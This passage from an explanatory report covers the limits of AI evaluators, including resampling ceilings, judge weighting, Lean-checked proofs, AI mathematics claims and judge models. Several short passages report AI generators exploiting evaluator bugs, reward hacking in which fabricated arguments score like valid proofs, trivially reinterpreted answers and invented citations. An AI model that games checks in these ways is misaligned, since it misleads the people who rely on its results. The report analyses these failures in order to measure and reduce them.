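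| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

When breakdowns are rare, a bigger search first helps and then loses the whole gain, because it becomes almost certain to include a broken score. The circle-packing programs that scored over ten billion in the experiments by Ishibashi and colleagues had such scores, though in that case the generator produced them by exploiting the evaluator. It helps to consider the ten highest-scoring candidates instead of only the top one. Out of 1,000 candidates, the top ten will include about one broken score, and their average true value is still about 1.7.

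Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* applies this to training a model against a score, where developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. It shows that this penalty may not prevent true value from collapsing if the score's errors have heavy tails, though true value can keep rising if the errors are mild enough.

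### Why more attempts stop helping

A loop can also generate candidates until one passes a check. With a perfect checker, this eventually works for any problem the generator has some chance of solving. If the checker makes mistakes, the candidate that passes is a random member of the accepted group, so its chance of being good is the precision from the acceptance formula. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't make an accepted candidate more likely to be good.

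*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact chance of selecting a good candidate in N attempts at a single task. It is the precision times 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that the evaluator accepts any one candidate. For the molecules, s is 5.85% and the precision is 15.4%, so the chance of selecting a good one is 7% after 10 attempts, 15.3% after 100, and never more than 15.4%. Yet the chance that the candidates include at least one good molecule is 63% after 100 attempts and almost 100% after 1,000.

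The gap between finding and recognizing a solution also appears in real data. Iyengar reports that, on a set of competition mathematics problems, repeated attempts by the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually included a correct answer 98% of the time, but choosing the most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

The main experiment on this ceiling, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), used short programming tasks. Models wrote at least 200 programs per task for the HumanEval+ benchmark and 50 per task for MBPP+. Each benchmark adds many more cases to an older set of tests. The original tests served as the evaluator, and a program counted as truly correct if it also passed the extended ones. Programs that passed only the original tests often failed on unusual inputs, such as an empty list.

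Weaker models produced these false positives at a higher rate. Several models' passing programs were correct less often than the first attempts of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, so even unlimited attempts could not bring those models up to GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

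Stroebl and colleagues counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each false positive as a loss. When the loss was 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they tested this way, even though there was no penalty for the attempts themselves. In a simplified mathematical version with a loss of 10, the best number was zero for almost every model.

Extra attempts can do harm because the easy tasks drop out early, leaving mostly hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues describe 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The chance that a task is hard rises from 42% to 83% after one rejection and to 97% after two. On a hard task, the next attempt has a 13% chance of producing a correct program and a 22% chance of producing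 a wrong one that passes.

These models are from 2024, and today's would solve most of the tasks on the first attempt. The arithmetic implies a ceiling for any generator, but its height depends on the generator and the tests. A stronger generator doesn't necessarily raise the ceiling, because its mistakes may be harder to catch. On three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that the share of *wrong* programs that pass the check rises with the generator's ability. Stronger models can still have higher precision, since they write fewer wrong programs.

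### Random errors and exploited errors

The acceptance formula treats the false-positive rate as fixed. This is reasonable for a noisy instrument, whose errors don't depend on what the generator does. But selection and training both favor candidates that exploit the evaluator, so the rate can rise during a run. If it rises from 5% to 50% in the molecule example, the share of accepted candidates that are good falls from 15% to under 2%. A chemist who measured the false-positive rate on ordinary molecules before the run would still expect 15%.

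Measuring a candidate again can distinguish random errors from persistent ones. In the example with normally distributed errors, the highest scorer of 1,000 candidates has an average score of 4.58, but only 2.29 on average when measured again. A candidate that exploits a bug gets the same high score every time.

Some persistent errors are not exploits. The programs that mishandled an empty list passed because the tests did not cover that case, and the models in the experiment had not been trained against those failures. Stroebl and colleagues point out that developers also use checks like these to choose training examples, so false positives can end up in the data for the next model. They suspect that this limits what weaker models can learn but did not test it.

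### Combining weak checks

A majority vote among several unreliable judges can lower precision, the share of accepted answers that are good. Suppose 10% of the answers are good and each judge accepts a good answer 90% of the time. A third of the bad answers are tempting, and each judge accepts those 75% of the time but never accepts the other bad answers. With one judge, 29% of the accepted answers are good. With a majority vote among very many judges, nearly all the good answers and nearly all the tempting ones pass, and the share falls to 25%.

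According to Iyengar, with unlimited attempts, voting lowers precision exactly when it increases the acceptance of bad answers by a larger factor than that of good ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500, which contains mathematics problems, but not on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges. In the made-up example, a stricter rule that requires all five judges to accept raises the share of accepted answers that are good to 45%, but it also rejects 41% of the good answers.

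**Weaver** gives more weight to the better judges. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built from 33 open models, some prompted as judges and others trained to score answers. Weaver turns each model's scores into yes-or-no votes and drops the least useful models. It then estimates the accuracy of the rest, mainly from how often they agree. It uses known answers for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate the share of answers that are correct.

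It may seem odd that agreement can reveal accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and judges A, B and C each accept half of all answers. If they were guessing independently, any two of them would both accept 25%. In fact, A and B both accept 41%, while A and C both accept 33%, as do B and C. Call each judge's advantage over guessing a, b and c, so that A accepts a share 0.5 + a of the correct answers and 0.5 − a of the wrong ones. If the judges' errors are independent, the excess agreement between A and B equals a × b. This gives three equations:

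- a × b = 0.16
- a × c = 0.08
- b × c = 0.08

If the judges are better than guessing, the only solution is a = b = 0.4 and c = 0.2, which means A and B are right 90% of the time and C is right 70% of the time. A yes from A multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 9, and a yes from C multiplies them by only 2.3. Weaver solves a larger version of this problem by finding the accuracies that best fit all the pairs at once.

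The calculation gives wrong estimates when judges share errors. Suppose each of the three is right 70% of the time, but B is a copy of A. A and B then always agree, so the same equations put their accuracy at 100% and C's at 58%. With 33 models, one copied judge would distort the estimates less, but models that tend to make the same mistakes can still look more accurate than they are.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on four sets of exam questions, with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. On average, the answers Weaver picked matched the answer key 87.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the first answer and 72.2% for the most common answer. A perfect evaluator would have reached 91.9%. Weaver's weighting of its scoring models matters, because picking answers by a plain average of ten highly rated scoring models reached only 69.1%.

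The generator often answered these questions correctly on the first attempt. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver had trouble with a harder set of competition problems because so few of the answers were correct. They also found that each additional judge helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

### Validators for unsolved questions

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, tried automatic evaluation on questions without an answer key. They selected 500 from about three million unanswered questions on the Stack Exchange websites, mostly in science and mathematics. Their validators are meant to weed out wrong answers before people look at the rest. The main one has three stages, and an answer has to pass each of them to reach the next:

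1. A language model guesses the question from the answer and compares it with the real one.
2. It looks for factual and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

Each stage runs three times, and all three verdicts have to be positive.

Nie and colleagues first tested their validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark with known solutions. About 13% of the answers were correct. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was simply asked to judge them, it accepted 91% of the correct answers and 89% of the wrong ones, so its verdict gave almost no indication of whether an answer was correct. The three-stage validator with OpenAI's o3 accepted 34% of the correct answers and about 11% of the wrong ones, for a precision of 31%. A version that required two different models to agree had the highest precision, 40%, but accepted only a quarter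 of the correct answers. It judged about 85% of all answers correctly, slightly fewer than the roughly 87% that an evaluator would get right by rejecting everything.

On the unsolved questions, the best model in the study, o3-pro, got 75 of its 500 answers (15%) past the validator. People checked 46 of these and found 4 correct. Across all models, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed. People checked 91 of them and found correct answers to 10, or 11%. Nie and colleagues warn that this sample leans towards wrong answers, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. The share for all 144 questions would be 7% if none of the 53 unchecked questions had a correct answer, and 44% if all of them did. A common failure was citing references that don't exist, which the validator had no way to look up.

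A pass rate of 15% is a poor measure of how many questions a model has solved. If the validator accepts 11% of wrong answers, as it did with o3 on the exam questions, a model that gets everything wrong would still pass on about 55 of 500 questions. The actual rate depends on the model, though, and none of GPT-4o's answers passed. The leaderboard in UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* lists 88 passes for the newer GPT-5, the most of any model, but no answers that people have confirmed as correct.

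The base rate of correct answers explains much of the difference between Weaver and UQ. In a small sample of 25 unsolved questions, people accepted only one of 100 answers from four models. Based on the validator's rates on the exam questions, its approval roughly triples the odds that an answer is correct. This would raise a base rate of 68% to 87%, but a base rate of 1% to only 3%.

### Where to spend the effort

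For the molecules, raising the base rate from 1% to 10% helps about as much as cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to just under 0.5%, and it may be easier. Georgiev and colleagues improved AlphaEvolve's candidates by showing it a known construction, without changing the evaluator. A stronger generator can also raise the base rate, but some of the gain is lost if its mistakes are harder to catch. At a base rate of 10%, 67% of the accepted candidates are good if the false-positive rate stays at 5%, but only 40% are if it rises to 15%.

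A second check should fail for different reasons from the first, and the only way to know whether it does is to test both on candidates of known quality. However, a more independent panel of judges isn't always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and its majority vote improved from 90.0% to 91.5% correct. But the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3% on their own, even though they shared many errors.

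Expensive checks should come last. Suppose a laboratory test costs $100 per molecule and makes no mistakes, while running the program costs almost nothing. Testing all 10,000 molecules costs $1 million and finds all 100 good ones, or $10,000 per good molecule. Testing only the 585 that pass the program finds 90 good ones at $650 each. Adding a second independent program leaves about 106 molecules to test, of which 81 are good, at about $130 per good molecule. The same approach works for scores. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates gives an expected true value of 2.29. Using a perfect check to pick the best of the top 50 raises that to roughly 3.15, close to the 3.24 from checking all 1,000.

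The best way to divide a budget between more candidates and more checking depends on the problem. Iyengar's method estimates the error rates from a small pilot with known answers and uses them to choose the split. On seven benchmarks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible split, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting. For an unsolved problem, the pilot has to use related problems with known answers, or candidates that have already been through the full check.

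Some of those expensive checks should go to candidates that the cheap evaluator rejected, to estimate how many good ones it misses. On the exam questions, the three-stage validator with o3 rejected about two-thirds of the correct answers. For the unsolved questions, people reviewed rejected answers only in the sample of 100. That sample contained one correct answer, far too few to estimate how many the validator missed.

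## Checking proofs of unsolved mathematical problems

A computer can check a mathematical proof almost without error, as long as someone writes the proof in a formal language. The software that does this is called a *proof assistant*, and the AI results below used one named Lean. Lean's false-positive rate is close to zero, so nearly every proof it accepts is valid, even if only one in a thousand proposed proofs is valid. But a valid proof may prove a different statement from the one its author intended, and the result may be decades old or of little interest.

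### What Lean checks

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines an even number as one that equals k + k for some whole number k. If the two numbers are a + a and b + b, their sum is (a + b) + (a + b), which has the required form. Most readers would accept that rearrangement without comment, but in Lean every step has to follow from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem, such as a + b = b + a. Automatic tools fill in many of these steps. A compact core program, the kernel, then checks the whole proof in the same way whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote it.

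Lean lets authors leave gaps in a proof by marking an unfinished step with "sorry" or assuming a claim as an axiom. These gaps are easy to find, because Lean can list everything unproved that a theorem depends on. A bug in the kernel is harder to rule out, so people sometimes run a second checker written by someone else. Anthropic's instructions for one of its proofs include such a check, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The proof, by an internal Claude model, concerns Valiant's conjecture from 1979, which says there is no efficient way to calculate the permanent of a matrix, a certain large sum of products.

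### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

The kernel can't check whether a definition matches what its author meant. If the definition above only required an even number to equal k for some whole number k, every whole number would be even, and Lean would accept a proof that 5 is even. Real mistakes are harder to spot. A formula copied from a paper can look the same in Lean but mean something else. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one in Lean gives 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5, not 3.

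Someone has to find such mistakes by reading. Leo de Moura, a co-founder of Lean, told a conference that checking whether the statements and definitions capture a paper's intent is "still going to be a human activity" (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, 2026). At the same conference, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warned that Lean's libraries lack a lot of existing mathematics. If a definition is missing, the AI that writes the proof may have to write the definition too, and a mistake there can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. Anthropic's notes on the Valiant proof state that "No human mathematician has checked the proof", and that Lean's check covers the statements in the formal files, which may not capture everything the 70-page paper claims.

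Reading the statement is still far less work than refereeing the proof. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean proof is about 17 million lines long, too much for anyone to read, but reviewers need to read only the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms. Lean's main library, Mathlib, already had a short formal statement of the hypothesis to compare it with. Alpöge said in his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the formalization makes no assumptions. According to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, two organizations that maintain Lean and its library examined the proof and said they were fully confident it is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute,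 which offers a million dollars for a solution, also requires publication in a journal, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance among mathematicians.

### Old results and unimportant ones

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were correct, but other people had already published them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the online database of Erdős problems, explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom had missed, which is useful but not what OpenAI had claimed. Lean would have accepted these proofs too, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new.

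A proof assistant is even less able to check whether a result is important. Twenty-five leading mathematicians wrote in an open letter, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding, and that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could harm the field. At the Stanford conference, Terence Tao suggested testing instead whether "someone can give a talk about it and take questions". A valid 17-million-line proof can fail this test until someone explains its ideas.

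### From a search program to a formal proof

Georgiev and colleagues combined several AI tools in their work on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction of a grid. The grid has p points along each side, where p is prime, and wraps around at the edges. In three dimensions with p = 5, there are 125 points and 31 directions, with 25 parallel lines in each direction. A program can easily test whether a set contains at least one line in every direction, but their claim covers infinitely many primes, so it needs a proof.

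The search program AlphaEvolve found a construction but could test it only for particular primes. Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini model that reasons for longer before it answers, then wrote a proof that the construction works. That proof could have contained a mistake, so AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes Lean proofs, formalized the argument for three dimensions.

A mistake in the three-dimensional result would have to be in the formal statement, and it might show up as a disagreement between the general formula and the search program's counts for particular primes. The four-dimensional proof was too hard to formalize, so people checked it by hand, and they could also have missed a mistake in the argument.

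If a proof was considered too hard to formalize in 2025, that may have been due more to the tools available then than to the proof itself. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, largely on its own.

### Aletheia and the 700 Erdős problems

Most mathematical proofs are in ordinary language, including those from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research system built on Deep Think. One part of the system proposes a solution, a second looks for errors, and a third revises it. The cycle repeats until the second part accepts the solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts. Aletheia can also report that it has failed, which saves people from reading a hopeless proof.

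Aletheia looks up its references on the web. This greatly reduced the number of invented titles and authors, but it still sometimes misreports what a real paper contains, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. On 30 hard problems in the style of the Mathematical Olympiad, it was right 95.1% of the time. On harder, PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%.

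Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's database then listed as open. People could clearly grade 200 of the answers:

| Result | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only for a trivial reading of the question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The team called the 50 answers in the middle row "mathematically empty" because Aletheia had interpreted each question in a way that made it easy. A made-up example uses a real question from Erdős, who asked how few different distances there can be between n points in the plane. If nothing says that the points have to be in different places, one can put them all on the same spot, and the only distance is zero. The argument is valid, but any mathematician would know that Erdős didn't mean this. Lean will also accept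 the empty proof if the formal statement introduces n points without requiring them to be different.

A grader who looked only for mathematical errors would have passed 63 answers, nearly five times as many as were useful. The 13 useful answers are 6.5% of the 200 gradable ones but less than 2% of all 700 problems, although the answers that people couldn't clearly grade may include a few more successes. Even the useful answers were modest, since the team described the problems those answers solved as rather elementary.

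Aletheia can decline to answer, so most of the 137 wrong answers had presumably passed its own checker. The checker probably missed these errors partly because the same underlying model writes and checks the proofs. Checks in ordinary language can still be useful. In related work, Deep Think found a serious error in a cryptography paper that human reviewers had missed, and independent experts confirmed the error. If a formula has numerical consequences, a program can do part of the checking. In a calculation of radiation from cosmic strings (hypothetical threads of energy in space), numerical tests eliminated more than 80% of about 600 candidate solutions early on.

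People also disagree about proofs. In the first round of the First Proof test, mathematicians posed ten research questions whose proofs they had not yet released. Aletheia seemed to solve six, but the experts were divided on one. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that OpenAI's model seemed to solve five.

Later results on Erdős problems are hard to compare with Aletheia's because they use different sets of problems. The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* reports that Google DeepMind researchers claimed in 2026 that another system, AlphaProof Nexus, had solved nine of 353 open problems. In September 2026, Epoch AI, the research organization behind the FrontierMath benchmark, released FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems. One more solution raises the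 score by about 1.5 percentage points on 68 problems, but by only 0.14 on 700. More importantly, Aletheia's 700 were all the problems the database listed as open, while any smaller set depends on someone's choice of problems. With any set, someone still has to check that a reported solution answers the intended question and search the literature before calling it new.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

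By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was claiming much bigger results. Its model had disproved a geometry conjecture that Erdős posed in 1946, which the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called a "spectacular solution", according to The Washington Post. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* reports ten more results on 1 August, including new limits on how densely spheres can fit together in high dimensions and a disproof of a long-standing conjecture by Alain Connes. On 8 September, OpenAI said that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on the problem for about a year, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their work and raced to publish first, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*.

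On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from one unreleased model that had tried about 4,000 problems. The results include a large step toward the Riemann hypothesis, released six weeks before Alpöge's announcement. Most results took about three hours of computing on average, at the level of ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI published Lean proofs for many of the manuscripts. It said that some of the others could contain errors, and promised to publish corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The total has since fallen to 719, and thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. This is what one would expect if the formal check works, but it is little evidence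 of how many errors remain in the other papers without Lean proofs. If an informal check let through a wrong but plausible proof for 2% of the 4,000 problems, it would add 80 wrong manuscripts, which is a lot for a collection of this size.

There was little expert confirmation of the proofs in the first days. *Slopocalypse*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, complained that the collection was disorganized. It also repeated social media reports that some proofs were wrong, and asked whether people could trust the Lean checks for hundreds of papers. Lean's kernel checks the proof steps, so the reasonable worry is whether the formal statements match the original problems, and people have to read hundreds of statements to check that.

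Lean can't verify how the model found the results. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. A proof can be correct even if the account of its discovery is wrong, but that account matters to anyone who wants to know what the model can do without human help.

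### The claim against the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which computer scientists had widely believed since 1999. The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, with at most three variables in each condition. The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every condition.

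Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods exist, but according to ETH there is a fixed number δ above 0 such that every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. An algorithm that needs only 2^√n steps would refute ETH, because √n is smaller than δn once n is large enough, however small δ is. Hundreds of papers use ETH to argue that other problems have no fast solution. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist, said around 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need another look.

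Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model found the proof on 16 October and Lean verified it the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* says the formal proof covers a slightly weaker time limit than the paper but still refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. To use invented numbers, suppose the paper proved a limit of 2^√n and the Lean file proved 2^(n^0.6). Either would refute the hypothesis, but the paper's sharper limit would still depend on an argument that only people can check.

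A formal claim about running time also depends on what counts as one step. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that an imaginary machine could solve problems like 3-SAT quickly if it could multiply numbers of any length in a single step. A Lean file that allowed such steps would prove nothing about real computers. Reviewers have to read the definitions to rule out this mistake.

The group reviewing the proof includes Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who proposed ETH, and Ryan Williams of MIT. The group had not reached a verdict as of 7 November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). Two weeks later, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026) outlined the argument for general readers. Siggy is a blogger with a doctorate in physics, so the outline suggests that people outside the field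 have begun to understand the proof, but it doesn't replace the experts' review. Anthropic has published its own disproof of ETH, also with a Lean version. A second proof makes the conclusion more likely, particularly if the two systems found their arguments independently.

### Who should check first

Checking proofs by hand is slow, and people get little credit for it. A typical proof takes half a year or more to review, according to Scientific American. In the second round of First Proof, the organizers paid experts to grade the AI's answers and brought them together at Harvard for two days. One of the organizers called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". A company that wants a quick verdict therefore has a reason to line up reviewers in advance.

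On 26 October, OpenAI tried three approaches to releasing AI-produced proofs. It released a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in harmonic analysis directly to the public. For ETH, it published the paper and the Lean proof and arranged for the expert group to examine them. The third result is that certain quantum field theories, including the theory of the force between quarks, exist in a mathematically rigorous sense. A group led by the Nobel laureate David Gross received this work first and decided to write its own account before the AI's materials come out. OpenAI said that participation was voluntary and unpaid, and that the researchers were free to discuss the work. It wrote, "We do not yet know which of these three approaches will be most useful", as quoted in The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*.

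One day earlier, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) had advised against choosing reviewers in advance. AGMAI is a panel of nine mathematicians and physicists, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Some news reports say that OpenAI created it, but AGMAI's website says that OpenAI approached some of the members about an advisory board and that they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that the members are unpaid and accept no limits on their public statements except confidentiality.

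According to the Czech site SMARTmania, the panel gave three reasons for its advice. People who see a proof early can start on follow-up papers before anyone else, a famous reviewer's name can make a claim look reliable before the review has begun, and a company may pick people who are friendly to it. The panel instead recommends scholarly repositories outside the company's control, formal proofs, and information on how the company chose the problems. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the panel also wants funding for the experts who analyze the results.

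Much of this was already in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which the panel published on 29 September after more than 600 mathematicians answered its survey. It begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If they do so anyway, and nobody yet understands a result, the panel wants them to:

- search the literature and credit earlier ideas, even if the model found them independently
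- rewrite each proof as a normal mathematical paper
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- formalize the proof as far as possible, and state clearly what remains unformalized
- explain how they chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

The request about failures matters because readers need that number to judge the successes. OpenAI gave a total of about 4,000 problems for its October release. According to Engadget, it left out the prompts and the computing time for individual problems, although thezvi quotes a line from one prompt. OpenAI also used its own GitHub repository and said it was still exploring community-hosted alternatives. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with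 OpenAI.

The panel's objections apply more strongly to OpenAI's physics group than to its ETH reviewers, because nobody outside the physics group can check the result until the full materials are public. Anyone can examine the ETH proof, so the reviewers' head start was probably only days. The reviewers also tried to limit how much OpenAI could borrow their reputations by writing that their involvement is not a certification, and they asked OpenAI for all of its raw data, which it agreed to publish. They don't all seem to want the same outcome. Williams had long doubted ETH and felt vindicated, while Impagliazzo would have preferred a human to find the proof, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

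If a Lean proof exists, the most urgent job is to check that the formal statement matches the claim. Anyone who knows both Lean and the subject can do this once the files are public, so there is little reason to give a few people priority. Explaining the proof takes longer and requires experts like those OpenAI recruited. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from an October summit of 32 mathematicians, takes a similar view of the two jobs. It recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that experts in each subject guide the libraries of definitions.

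The explaining also needs funding. The panel wants AI companies to provide the money but established nonprofit institutions to decide who gets it. OpenAI has promised to fund a conference on the ETH result and has given $5 million to the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics.

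## Language models as judges, critics and debaters

Many open-ended problems have no scoring program and no formal statement that a proof assistant could check. Nobody has written a function that measures whether an explanation is clear or a design is sensible. But a developer can ask a language model, called a *judge model*, to evaluate the answers, which takes seconds and works for anything people can put into words. A judge model can agree closely with a trusted standard on a fixed set of answers and still become useless during training, so developers have to separately measure how well it holds up when a generator trains against it.

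### Scores and rubrics

The simplest judge returns one number. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges rate responses from 0 to 9. Whole numbers can't separate two responses that both deserve a 7, so during training they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gave a 7 a probability of 60% and an 8 a probability of 40%, the score was 7.4.

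Some judges also get a correct reference answer to compare with the response. *RLLM* (Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues) treats judging with and without a reference as separate settings. An unsolved problem has no reference answer, so the judge has only the question and the response.

A *rubric* splits the judgment into written criteria, often with weights. The choice of weights can change which solution wins, even if the judge applies the rubric perfectly. Suppose a rubric for a village water filter gives 5 points for removing bacteria, 3 for using local parts and 2 for costing under $50. Design A removes bacteria and costs under $50, so it gets 7 points. Design B uses local parts and costs under $50, so it gets 5. If the rubric's author had chosen weights of 3, 4 and 3, A would get 6 and B would get 7, even though B leaves the bacteria in the water.

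Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *RLAC* that the best way to combine criteria often differs from one prompt to the next. They ask, for example, whether a program's handling of even numbers should count for more than its handling of primes. The list of criteria can also be endless, because a program can fail on any of infinitely many inputs.

### Comparisons and ratings

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two candidates and picks the better one. The *Bradley–Terry formula* turns many such verdicts into ratings. If candidates A and B have ratings a and b, then:

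chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If A wins 15 of 20 comparisons with B, the odds are 3 to 1, so their ratings differ by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to both ratings changes nothing. A high rating shows only that a candidate beats the others, not that it is good.

A third candidate, C, makes it possible to test the ratings. If B also wins 15 of 20 comparisons with C, then A is about 2.2 above C and should beat C 90% of the time. If C usually beats A, no single scale fits the verdicts, and the judge may be looking at different qualities in different pairs.

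Developers also use the formula to train a *reward model*, which gives each response a number without writing any reasoning. People choose one response from each pair, and the training loss for that pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model's ratings give to the chosen response. A probability of 75% gives a loss of 0.29, while 25% gives a loss of 1.39 and a larger change to the model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the result as a lossy compression of what people want. Very different responses, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can get the same number.

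Comparing two answers can be steadier than scoring each one separately, because some of the judge's errors cancel. Suppose answer A deserves a 7 and answer B a 6, but the judge is sometimes a point too strict or too generous. If it scores them separately, A can get a 6 and B a 7. If it sees them side by side, it is equally strict with both, and A still comes out ahead. But a judge that prefers long or confident answers will prefer them in a comparison too. Many judges also favour a position, such as the first answer shown, so Whitehouse and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders.

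Comparisons also need more computing. For eight responses, scoring each one once takes 8 judge calls, comparing every pair in both orders takes 56, and comparing one randomly chosen response with each of the others, also in both orders, takes 14. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with single scores.

If the judge compares a generator's responses only with one another, their average share of wins is always one half, however good they become. *Tournament Style RL* solves this by having the judge compare each response with a fixed set of ranked reference answers that span a range of quality. The response's score is the share of these comparisons it wins. With eight reference answers, a response that wins six comparisons scores 0.75, and one mistaken verdict changes the score by only 0.125. The method gave better results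 than existing ones on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs blind also preferred those it produced.

However, the fixed answers cap the score at 1, so a response that beats all eight gets the same score as a much better one. To find something better than any known answer, the developer has to keep adding stronger references and, as with a rebuilt test, rescore the old candidates.

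### Agreement on fixed answers

Researchers usually test a judge by counting how often it agrees with expert labels on a set of responses. This can give a judge credit for reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) therefore have a judge first say whether a solution is flawed and then name the flaw, and they score the two answers separately. Their five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed which solutions are correct and marked the error in most of the flawed ones.

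If half of the solutions are flawed, a judge that calls everything flawed gets half of the verdicts right without finding a single error. Recchia and colleagues also collected arguments that correctly call a computer program wrong but blame the wrong part of it. A test that checks only verdicts would count these arguments as fully correct. A judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason may rely on a surface feature of the flawed solutions that could be missing from harder ones. The second test also has a weakness, because a Claude model decides whether the judge's explanation matches the expert's.

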